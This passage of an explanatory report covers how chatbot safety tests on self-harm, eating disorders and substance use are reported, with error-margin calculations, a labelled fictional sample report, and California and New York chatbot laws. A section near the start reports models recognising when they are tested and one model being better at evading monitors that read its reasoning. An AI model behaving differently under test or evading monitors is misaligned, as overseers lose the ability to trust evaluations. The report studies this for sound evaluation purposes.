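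GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 on the raw score but slightly better on the adjusted score. The adjustment is reasonable, since an unnecessarily long answer can bury the important advice, but if a company published only one of these scores, readers couldn't judge for themselves whether the model had improved.

OpenAI also corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results 19 days after publishing them, because it had set up the test incorrectly. It recorded the correction in a public change log. Outsiders can't easily find errors like this in a private test, because they can't run it themselves.

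A developer can keep scores comparable by running the old test alongside the new one for at least one generation of models. If it changes the grader, it can regrade the old answers with the new grader. Either method would show how much of a change in scores came from the model.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results predict a model's behaviour in real use only if the model behaves the same way during tests. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes includes a statement that the conversation is a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

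OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The new model was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Discussing the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and therefore treats an unchanged score on a newer model as a sign of decline.

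Apollo Research found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At GPT-6 Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested had distorted one of its results. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and counted how often each model was flagged for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer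 flags, so those tasks did not account for the improvement. Because the check relies on what the models write in their reasoning, it cannot rule out that they recognised a test without mentioning it.

These figures come from tests of deception and coding, and the rate in conversations about self-harm could be higher or lower. Simulated patients do not always write like real ones, as the early versions of VERA-MH showed, and this may help a model recognize a test. A model that detects a test might answer with special care, or it might be careless because nobody could be hurt.

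The possible size of the first effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the test conversations and always answers those safely. If the test shows a failure rate of *F*, the failure rate in conversations that the model takes to be real is

*f* = *F* / (1 − *r*).

With a score of 0.95, the measured failure rate, *F*, is 5%. If the model recognised 41.1% of the conversations as tests, the true failure rate, *f*, would be 8.5%, and at 50.6% it would be 10.1%. Under these assumptions, awareness at the levels Apollo found could hide up to about half the failures. That error is serious, but smaller than the error of treating a score on a deliberately hard test as a failure rate in ordinary use. If the model recognised 90% of the conversations, the true failure rate would be ten times the measured rate.

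Tests built from real conversations are harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use. Anthropic uses conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles that users shared anonymously through a feedback button. A newer model continues each conversation from the middle. It treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so the test measures whether it can change course after a bad start. The results don't measure how often the newer model goes wrong in new conversations, because older Claude models wrote the earlier replies and the newer one might never have got into the same situation.

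### Reasons for withholding details

A complete test on self-harm would contain questions about methods, and the failed answers would contain instructions. Publishing them could hurt vulnerable readers and show others how to get around a model's refusals. Publication can also make a test unreliable, because a model may learn the questions and expected answers during training, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI compares this to evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested, because in both cases a good score may not reflect normal behaviour.

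Privacy is another reason to withhold test items that come from real users. Someone who describes a suicide attempt, their school and their family can be identifiable even after a company removes their name. Companies may also treat their system prompts, classifier thresholds and methods for generating test conversations as trade secrets, because competitors could copy them.

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | Does it cover overall results? |
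| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Prompts, harmful answers, methods of getting round safeguards | No |
| Contamination | Questions, expected answers, detailed scoring rules | No |
| Privacy | Conversations and personal details | Only where a group is very small |
| Trade secrets | System prompts, thresholds, technical methods | Rarely |

Reporting that a model failed 30 of 600 questions about eating disorders gives nobody information they could use to injure themselves, and a model cannot learn the answers from it. The exceptions are narrow. A result for three 13-year-olds in one small town could identify them, so a company should combine it with other results. A breakdown by technique could point an attacker to the weakest safeguard, so a company should fix that safeguard before publishing the breakdown, but this does not justify concealing the overall failure rate. The failure rate also does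 not reveal how many users a company has or how many are in crisis, which the company might argue is commercially sensitive.

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gives margins of error for its fixed jailbreak tests and reports that Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks, without printing the prompts. It could also publish the number of test items and margins of error for its tests on self-harm, eating disorders and substance use without printing those prompts. Anthropic already publishes margins of error for its multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm.

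## How a red-team result should be reported

A company can publish a harmful-response rate without revealing its prompts, but the rate can mislead readers who don't know how the company ran the test. The length of the conversation, for example, can greatly change the result. In the September 2026 tests for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, the 17 chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply to suicidal thoughts in 99.7% of conversations. After the simulated user first declined help, Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals.

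### What a reader needs to know

The checklist below starts from the questions that a parent, regulator or researcher would ask about a test.

| Reader's question | What the report should contain |
| --- | --- |
| Is this the product people use now? | Product, version, test dates, and whether testers used the app or the API |
| Does the result apply to this user? | Settings, registered age, and how long the account had existed |
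| How hard were the questions? | Source and number of prompts, and whether testers chose them to provoke failures |
| How precise is the rate? | Repeats of each prompt, and the error margin |
| What happened after the first answer? | Number of turns, and how the tester reacted to a refusal |
| What counted as harmful? | Definition of harm, and severity levels |
| Would other graders agree? | Who graded, what they knew about the product, and how often they agreed |
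| Which subjects went badly? | Counts for each category |
| Did the chatbot pass by refusing everything? | Share of harmless requests it refused |
| Has the company fixed the problem? | Fixes, and results of retests |
| What is missing? | What the company withheld, why, and who has it |
| Who had a stake in the result? | Who paid for the test, and who could change the report |

The version and date matter because products change quickly. Six of the 17 models came out while that study was under way. The researchers tested five chatbots in both an older and a newer version, and in every pair the newer one stopped recommending help sooner.

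How long the account has existed can matter as much as the user's registered age. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT, the only parental alerts came from accounts that testers had used for weeks. Testers who use the API also choose the temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering it to get steadier results, because this changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model gives a harmful one-word answer 30% of the time and a safe one 70%. At temperature zero it always picks the more likely answer, so the test would find no failures.

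A single harmful-response rate counts a suicide plan and a careless diet tip equally, so the report needs severity levels. More elaborate scales may not help. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers on eight five-point scales. Ratings of how severe the harm could be and how likely it was had a correlation of 0.91, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished between the two. Two or three levels that describe what the answer contains, such as usable instructions for a potentially fatal act, are probably easier to apply.

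The psychiatrists also disagreed with each other, even after 90 minutes of joint training. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. Disagreement about suicide and self-harm was among the greatest. When rating whether a chatbot had made its limits clear, one psychiatrist gave high marks only if it reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be giving therapy. When the more lenient psychiatrist gave an answer 4 out of 5, the stricter one gave it 2 in 96% of cases, so an average of 3 would represent neither view.

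A report should therefore show how the verdict varies from grader to grader. The clinicians who checked VERA-MH agreed much more after training on narrower questions, so a clearer rubric can probably remove some of the disagreement, but not all of it. If an AI does the grading, *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators compare its verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. That guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. In the study of declined help, one researcher coded 100 replies without seeing the AI's verdicts, and the team reported only the measures on which the researcher and the AI agreed well. But because only one person coded the replies, the team could not tell how often two people would have agreed.

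The report should include over-refusals because companies can lower the harmful-response rate by making a chatbot refuse more. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) criticises child-safety tests for treating refusal as the main safeguard and for flagging some prompts that a chatbot could reasonably answer. Testers can measure over-refusal by including harmless requests on the same subjects, such as a student's question about suicide statistics.

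Counting referrals to outside help has a similar weakness. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help the longest, but after the user changed the subject, it asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies. Across all the chatbots, when a reply urged a reluctant user to seek help, the chatbot asked what was stopping them only 2% of the time.

### The error margin on *Fake Friend*

In *Fake Friend*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) judged 638 of 1,200 API answers harmful, or 53%. An error margin shows how far such a figure could be from the true rate by chance. By convention it is wide enough to include the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For *n* independent answers, of which a share *p* is harmful, the margin is

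1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* = 0.532 and *n* = 1,200, this gives 0.028, or about 3 percentage points, so the true rate would probably be between 50% and 56%.

CCDH sent each of its 60 prompts 20 times, and all the harmful answers came from 36 of those prompts, so the answers were not independent.

The correlation between repeats, *ρ*, is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between prompts. If *ρ* is 0, the verdicts on two answers to the same prompt are no more alike than verdicts on answers to different prompts. If *ρ* is 1, repeating a prompt always gives the same verdict.

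CCDH did not publish results for each prompt, but its totals give the lowest possible value of *ρ*. Twenty-four prompts had a harmful share of zero, and the other 36 averaged 638/720, or 0.886. The lowest value assumes that all 36 had exactly that share, since any differences among them would increase the variation between prompts and raise *ρ*.

The design effect then shows how many times larger the sample would have to be to make up for the repetition. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the formula, which comes from survey research:

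design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of answers per prompt. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of answers judged harmful, *p* | 638 / 1,200 | 0.532 |
| Total variation in verdicts | 0.532 × 0.468 | 0.249 |
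| Smallest possible variation between prompts | (36/60) × 0.886² − 0.532² | 0.188 |
| Correlation between repeats, *ρ* | 0.188 / 0.249 | at least 0.76 |
| Design effect | 1 + 0.76 × 19 | about 15 |
| Effective sample | 1,200 / 15.4 | about 78 |
| Error margin | 1.96 × √(0.249 / 78) | about 11 points |

The true rate for prompts of this kind could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 64%. Even if each prompt got the same verdict every time, the effective sample would be 60 and the margin 13 points, so the correct margin is between 11 and 13 points. Miller recommends averaging the results for each prompt and calculating the margin from the 60 averages, a shortcut that gives almost the same answer.

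Sending each prompt 100 times would have raised the effective sample size only from 78 to 79, and sending it five times would still have given about 74. If CCDH had sent 240 similar prompts five times each, it would have collected the same number of answers, 1,200, but cut the margin of error to about 6 points.

The results for each category are less precise still, because each had only 20 prompts. If *ρ* was the same in all three, the margin for each is about 19 points. The 22-point gap between eating disorders (66%) and suicide and self-harm (44%) is smaller than its margin of about 26 points. *Fake Friend* alone therefore cannot show that ChatGPT was worse on eating disorders, although other studies with different prompts also found chatbots weaker on that subject.

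The right margin also depends on whether the result is meant to describe only these 60 prompts or similar prompts in general. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, makes this distinction. The 11-point margin applies to similar prompts in general. For these 60 prompts alone, only the variation between repeats matters. That is at most 0.249 − 0.188 = 0.061, which gives a margin of about 1.4 points. The 3-point margin from the simple calculation is too wide for the 60 prompts and much too narrow for similar prompts in general.

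None of these margins covers mistakes by the graders or corrects for CCDH's deliberate choice of prompts likely to fail.

### Comparing a product before and after a fix

When testers send the same prompts to two models, or to one model before and after a fix, they can compare the results prompt by prompt. This usually gives a smaller margin of error, because both models tend to struggle with the same prompts.

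In CCDH's later comparison, GPT-5 gave 11 more harmful answers than GPT-4o to the same 120 prompts, a difference of 9.2 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference would be 12.6 points if CCDH had used separate prompts for each model, but it is probably smaller because the prompts were the same. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be 8.9 points, just below the difference. CCDH could show whether the difference exceeds the margin by publishing its verdict on each model's answer to each numbered prompt, without the prompts' wording.

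A retest also needs new prompts, because the company may have fixed only the exact questions that failed.

### Repeated tries and tests with no failures

A low average rate can still mean that someone who keeps asking is likely to get a harmful answer. If a prompt gets a harmful answer with probability *p* each time, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *k* tries is

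1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If the chance of a failure on each try is *p* = 2%, the chance of at least one failure is 18% in ten tries and 64% in 50. The 50 tries could come from one persistent teenager or from 50 teenagers who each ask once.

The formula works for a single prompt but can be far off when applied to an average over many prompts. If every *Fake Friend* prompt had failed 53% of the time, practically all 60 would have produced at least one harmful answer in 20 tries, but only 36 did. The formula can also be wrong within a single conversation, where each try may influence the next. Counting the prompts that failed at least once is therefore better than estimating the number from the average.

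A report should give the average failure rate, the share of prompts that failed at least once, and the number of tries. The API test in *Fake Friend* had an average failure rate of 53%, and 60% of prompts failed at least once in 20 tries. The share that failed at least once can only stay the same or rise with more tries, so readers should not compare that figure between a test that used five tries and one that used 50. Testers should also explain what kind of use they mean to represent. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the international AAIMES Network, contrasts a single attempt with a user who asks the same thing in hundreds of different ways.

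A chatbot can pass every test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest plausible rate, approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. No failures in 100 tests still allows a rate of up to about 3%, and showing that a failure occurs less than once in 1,000 conversations takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

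In *Fake Friend*, 24 prompts produced no harmful answers, but each was tried only 20 times, so any of them could still have a failure rate of up to about 15%.

Repeats weaken this kind of evidence too. In the study of declined help, each chatbot recommended outside help at some point in all 150 of its conversations. If those conversations were independent, up to about 2% of similar conversations could still lack a recommendation. But the researchers used only 15 opening messages, ten times each. If the repeats always gave the same result, the study would have just 15 independent tests per chatbot, and the upper limit would be nearly 20%.

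### Who should see what

Most of the checklist can be public, but the prompts and transcripts usually can't, because they could enable harm, contaminate future tests or identify users. The AAIMES Network recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. For chatbot safety tests, the levels could be as follows.

| Audience | What it receives |
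| --- | --- |
| Public | Everything on the checklist, and the number of failures for each numbered prompt without its wording |
| Regulators | The above, plus full scoring rules, system prompts, and results for each method of getting round a refusal |
| Auditors and vetted researchers | The above, plus prompts, transcripts and each grader's verdicts, under confidentiality rules |
| The developer, if an outsider ran the test | Every serious failure as soon as possible, with enough detail to fix it |

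CCDH printed all 60 *Fake Friend* prompts in its report, which allowed researchers at Slingshot AI to try them on newer models. Giving the prompts only to vetted researchers would keep most of that benefit, with less risk that people misuse the prompts or that they end up in training data.

Testers could also publish some prompts and withhold the rest to check whether a model has learned the published ones. The AAIMES Network warns that this substantially reduces contamination only if testers withhold a large part of the test, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar training material.

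If the prompts are secret, readers need another reason to trust the numbers. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) suggest giving the withheld details to an independent third party and including a statement from that party in the report. For a test on self-harm, the statement should confirm that the third party holds the complete prompts and transcripts and that the published counts match them. The company could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the prompt file. An auditor who later received the file could recompute the hash to check whether anyone had changed the file.

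The third party could also keep the records for later research. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that participants in a March 2026 workshop on the subject wanted a trusted organisation to hold sensitive conversations, so that researchers could study them without relying on any one AI company.

### Existing proposals

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed six red-team exercises from the early years of modern chatbots and found no standard for reporting them. Only three led to published examples of harmful behaviour. They listed questions for future exercises, covering the version tested, its safeguards, the testers and their resources, who may read the report, and the reasons for withholding anything.

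The questions about testers apply directly to tests on self-harm, substance use and eating disorders. In some red-team exercises, testers with limited time kept returning to subjects on which harmful answers were easy to get. A team with only an afternoon might find many bad answers about alcohol but never test a long conversation in which a suicidal user gradually reveals a plan. The questions do not cover the number of attempts, the error margin or the agreement between graders.

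STREAM fills those gaps, though McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria include reporting the number of test items, the exact model version, the safeguards in place, how the graders worked and how much they agreed, the number of runs, and the uncertainty in the results. They cover only the quality of the report, so a company could meet all of them by fully describing a poor test.

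Most of this also applies to self-harm, eating disorders and substance use, but two parts need changing. Testers looking for dangerous knowledge try to find the most a model can do, often with its safeguards off. Parents need to know what the finished app does with its safeguards on, both when a child asks once and when a child keeps trying. STREAM also calls for a comparison with human performance where feasible. The best comparison is probably a trained counsellor's response for a crisis conversation, and search engine results for a question about drugs.

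Another STREAM criterion is that developers state what result would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they decided this before the test. The tests described so far rarely meet it, but it would be especially useful. For example, an operator could commit in advance to delaying a release if more than 1% of answers about suicide were severely harmful, which would make a bad result harder to explain away.

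The nearest equivalent in health research is the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), used for studies of chatbots' health advice. CHART calls for full reporting of the model, the prompts, the standard for judging answers and any potentially harmful responses, according to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of advice to parents about vitamin D. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of vegetarian and vegan nutrition advice, followed CHART and treated the app with its recorded settings as what was being tested, which is also the right choice for most chatbot safety tests. The study of declined help also followed CHART but did not measure over-refusals or retest chatbots after a fix, so a safety report has to add both.

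No shared reporting standard for chatbot tests on mental health or child safety appears to have emerged in 2026. Saltz and Leibowicz report that the field still lacked shared definitions and common tests at the time of the March workshop, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. They also report that participants thought it was not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) is meant to help designers identify risks, not to standardise test reports.

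Government guidance from 2026 only partly fills the gap. A draft described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* has a section on reporting but covers only automated tests with fixed sets of questions. The international network's guidance on automated tests excludes red teaming and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which are the main kinds of test on self-harm. The network members' advice on what evaluators should share is broader and includes the evaluator's conflicts of interest, which STREAM's summary checklist omits.

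### A sample report

The following report is invented. Quillow does not exist, and all the organisations, dates and numbers are fictional.

**INVENTED EXAMPLE: Quillow safety test, October 2026**

| Item | Details |
| --- | --- |
| Product | Quillow app, version 3.2.1, tested 5–16 October 2026 |
| Accounts | 30 free accounts registered to 15-year-olds, each at least 14 days old; teen settings on, memory off |
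| Testers | An outside laboratory; Quillow's operator paid for the test and saw a draft but could not change the results |
| Prompts | 300 risky and 150 harmless opening messages in English, divided equally among three categories; clinicians wrote them from anonymised user questions, choosing difficult cases |
| Repeats and turns | 5 conversations per prompt, each with 10 user messages; the user turned down help once |
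| Definition of harm | Any reply that could contribute to injury, including a missed crisis |
| Severity | Severe: usable instructions or encouragement for a potentially fatal act. Serious: other encouragement, help with concealment, or a missed crisis. Moderate: other unsafe advice |
| Graders | An AI graded every conversation. Two outside clinicians separately graded 300 of the 1,500 risky ones, chosen at random (kappa 0.75), then settled their differences. The AI missed 4 of the 24 they judged harmful and wrongly flagged 3 others |

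| Result | Self-harm and suicide | Eating disorders | Substance use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful conversations | 20 of 500 (4% ± 3) | 60 of 500 (12% ± 5) | 35 of 500 (7% ± 4) |
| Severe | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Serious | 12 | 31 | 16 |
| Moderate | 8 | 25 | 14 |
| Prompts with at least one harmful conversation in 5 tries | 9 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Harmless requests refused | 30 of 250 (12% ± 7) | 20 of 250 (8% ± 6) | 45 of 250 (18% ± 8) |

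Error margins are in percentage points and allow for correlation between answers to the same repeated prompt (correlation 0.5, design effect 3). The test produced no severe failures on self-harm and suicide, but the true rate could be as high as about 2%. Because the prompts were difficult, these rates do not measure how often Quillow gives harmful answers in ordinary use.

*Fix and retest.* On 2 November the operator changed Quillow's instructions for questions about dieting. A week later, the harmful-response rate was 5% on the original eating-disorder prompts but 9% (± 4) on 100 new ones, so the improvement may not extend much beyond the original prompts. Refusals of harmless eating-disorder requests rose from 8% to 14% (± 7), a rise that could be due to chance.

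The operator has not published the prompts or transcripts, because they contain dangerous details and future models could learn the test from them. An independent auditor holds both and has confirmed that the counts above match the transcripts. Vetted researchers can apply to the auditor for access.

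## What disclosure laws require

Neither of California's two companion-chatbot laws will require an operator to publish a report like Quillow's. Adam's Law comes closer because, from 1 July 2027, operators that admit children must record some of the same information, but they can keep most of it private. The chaptered text of Adam's Law, the version the governor signed, does not require operators to publish their risk assessments or repeat them every year, although Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) describes the California law as requiring companies to publish annual risk assessments.

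### The risk assessment

Before an operator makes a new or substantially modified companion chatbot available in California, Section 21812 requires it to document an assessment of the chatbot's design, configuration and operation with respect to users under 18. The operator must also take and document measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it identifies. A substantial modification is an update that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance.

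The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each "covered harm" and describe the operator's methods at a high level. The operator must cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and describe any other tests it ran and any child safety organisation, expert or researcher it consulted in developing new tests. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests. That rule is useful because a model may have learned a public benchmark during training, and because benchmarks have gaps. The first MLCommons benchmark, for example, left out dieting advice. But the law sets no standard for an acceptable justification, and an operator can comply without consulting any outside expert.

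The four covered harms are foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe and foreseeable psychological harm to a reasonable child, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The law does not require separate results on self-harm, substance use and eating disorders, so an operator could combine all three under physical harm. If a chatbot failed 1% of 900 test questions about self-harm and 30% of 100 about eating disorders, its combined failure rate would be 3.9%, and readers of the summary would not learn that it handles eating disorders badly. The operator can also leave out the number of test questions, the margin of error and the agreement between graders.

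A chatbot already on the market in July 2027 appears to need no assessment until its operator substantially modifies it. An earlier version of the bill set that date as the deadline for a first assessment, according to bill summaries collected by CalMatters (2026), but legislators removed the deadline. Popular chatbots change so often that the missing deadline will matter mainly for apps that are rarely updated. Deciding which updates count as substantial will be harder. The operator makes that judgment first, and a chatbot's behaviour can change greatly under the same name, as happened with the GPT-5 API in 2025.

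An operator that bars children does not have to assess the risks to them. It only has to publish a high-level description of how it checks ages. In 2025, Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18, so it would not have to assess these risks if it keeps the ban. Some children get past age checks, and the law does not require anyone to assess the chatbot's risks to them.

### What becomes public

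An operator that admits children must publish a child safety policy on its website and keep it accurate. The table compares the policy with the assessment.

| Information | Risk assessment (not public) | Child safety policy (public) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test results | Summary for each covered harm | Not required |
| Test methods and benchmarks | High-level description and citations | Not required |
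| Experts consulted on new tests | Description | Not required |
| Measures to prevent harm | Documented | High-level description |
| Crisis protocol, age checks, default settings and data limits | Not specified | High-level description |
| Failures in each sensitive category | Not required | Not required |

A company could write in its policy that it works with clinicians and trains its chatbot not to encourage disordered eating. That would probably satisfy the law on this point whether the chatbot failed 1% of its tests or 40%.

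The operator does not have to send the assessment to the state either. An auditor will be able to read it, and the Attorney General will receive a summary of the audit under section 21814. A prosecutor who wants the assessment itself would probably have to get it through an investigation or a lawsuit.

The June 2026 draft of the bill would have made more information public than the signed law does. This table compares the two, using the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's description of the draft.

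| Subject | June 2026 draft | Law as signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before release of a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Attorney General's public report on audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports sent to the operator | Third parties could submit reports and read other people's | Third parties can submit reports |
| Notice to a parent with a linked account | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any covered harm | As soon as practicable, in an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm; a direct helpline connection can replace it |
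| Punitive damages | Available | Not listed |

Without readable incident reports, a parent who notices a chatbot praising a child's weight loss cannot easily find out whether other parents have seen the same thing. The Attorney General must set up a separate channel for complaints by January 2028, but the law does not require the office to publish the complaints it receives.

### Unequal protection for the three categories

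Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child towards self-harm, suicidal thoughts, narcotics, alcohol or disordered eating. Its narrower crisis protocol requires the operator to refer the child to a crisis service over suicide or self-harm. If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat, it must also connect the child directly with a helpline, notify a parent whose account is linked (unless that risks serious harm to the child), or both.

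| Requirement | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Substance use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measures against encouragement (Adam's Law) | Yes | Yes | Narcotics and alcohol |
| Crisis referral (Adam's Law) | Yes | No | No |
| Parental notice or helpline connection in an emergency (Adam's Law) | Yes | No | No |
| Annual count of crisis referrals (SB 243) | Yes | No | No |

A child who purges every day or mixes alcohol with pills may be in serious danger, but the protocol applies only if the operator treats that behaviour as self-harm. The June draft's parental notice would have included such a child because it applied to any covered harm. OpenAI has promised parental alerts about eating disorders since September 2026, which is more than the law will require.

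The word "encouraging" also leaves a gap, because an operator could argue that a dangerous plan does not encourage anything if it comes with a warning, as ChatGPT's typically did in *Fake Friend*. The law does not define "narcotics", which strictly means opioids, so a court may have to decide whether the word includes cannabis, stimulants or nicotine. Operators must try to stop a chatbot from telling children to hide that they use it, but the law has no such rule about helping them hide symptoms. The nearest provision covers discouraging a child from raising health concerns with a professional or an appropriate adult.

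### Penalties and private lawsuits

The Attorney General and certain other public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could therefore cost $50 million. The number of affected children is less clear when the violation is a missing document. If an operator releases a chatbot without a risk assessment, a prosecutor might count every child who used it, while the operator might argue that the omission affected nobody.

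A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over a breach of the crisis protocol, the safeguards and default settings, the notices that the chatbot is an AI, or the measures against harmful behaviour. They can recover actual damages and legal fees. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress.

Adam's Law does not let families sue an operator for skipping its risk assessment or publishing an inaccurate policy. Only public prosecutors can enforce those duties, and they do not automatically receive the risk assessments. A careless assessment might go unchallenged unless an auditor noticed it or a child was hurt.

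### SB 243's annual reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which protects users of all ages, already requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and to publish details of it. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. The report must give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing prohibited chatbot responses.

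The report can contain nothing else. The office must post data from it online, though the law does not specify which data or whether the office must name each operator.

A count of referrals shows that a safeguard was active but not how often it failed. Suppose two chatbots each make 10,000 correct referrals in a year, but the first had 11,000 conversations that called for one and the second had 40,000. The first missed 1,000 and the second missed 30,000, yet both would report 10,000. Unnecessary referrals would inflate the count, and the Youth AI Safety Institute found many in ChatGPT's answers about ADHD.

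*SB 243* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary, describes a July 2025 version of the bill that would have required more. Operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself, undergo regular independent audits, and publish a high-level summary of the audit results. Readers could have compared the number of detections with the number of referrals, although crises that the operator failed to detect would have been missing. The number of times a chatbot raised the subject would have been the closest thing to a public count of failures.

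A later floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), records that legislators replaced both counts with the count of referrals and removed the audits. TechNet, a technology trade group, says legislators dropped the audits after companies showed how burdensome and revealing the audits would be. The law still requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but operators do not have to report how often they find it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) points out that the law does not define these methods. It also warns that operators may have to analyse and keep sensitive conversations to detect a crisis, which could conflict with their duties under privacy law.

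SB 243 lets injured people sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors but keeps this right, so an adult harmed because an operator had no crisis protocol could still sue.

### New York bans outputs instead

New York's first companion-chatbot law took effect in November 2025. Its section *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators to maintain a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to a crisis service. At the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, operators must also tell users they are talking to an AI. The state can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards* (Carpenter Wellington, 2025).

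Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, S9051, on 28 October 2026. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill's text gives the same date, but Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June.

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature. The law bars operators from providing them to minors, or to anyone whose age they have not checked. One covers all three sensitive categories by prohibiting outputs that endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, illegal drug or alcohol use, or substance abuse. Because "facilitate" is broader than California's "encourage", a dangerous diet plan with a warning attached would be easier to challenge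 in New York.

S9051 does not require a risk assessment, a test report or a public safety policy. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and must run a website for complaints. The signed version omits two provisions of the bill as introduced, which would have let injured users sue and required courts to presume that a chatbot contributed to a self-inflicted injury it had encouraged.

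The New York law could still lead to more test results becoming public. California's law requires operators to take reasonable measures, so judging compliance depends on internal records. In New York, a transcript of a prohibited answer could itself be evidence of a violation. The transcript might even come from an adult researcher posing as a child, since the ban also protects users whose age the operator has not checked.

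The same rule could make companies wary of recording failed tests. A failed internal test is not itself a violation, because the law does not count the operator's own testers as users. But a log of failures would help the attorney general argue that real users had received similar answers. A regulator that wants honest testing may have to assure companies that it will not punish them merely for finding a fault and fixing it promptly.

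Some of New York's bans could also interfere with good care. An operator may not use information about a minor's health that the user disclosed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session, and the text has no exception for safety. If a child mentioned purging last week and asks for a diet today, the chatbot might have to ignore the earlier disclosure. California also requires memory to be off by default for children, but exempts information needed to keep the child safe.

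In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm. He said it might lead to a total ban on minors using these products. New York's law builds on the vetoed bill's language, according to two groups that asked California legislators to copy New York. Legislators in both states chose rules that leave the public without test results.

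### Rules elsewhere

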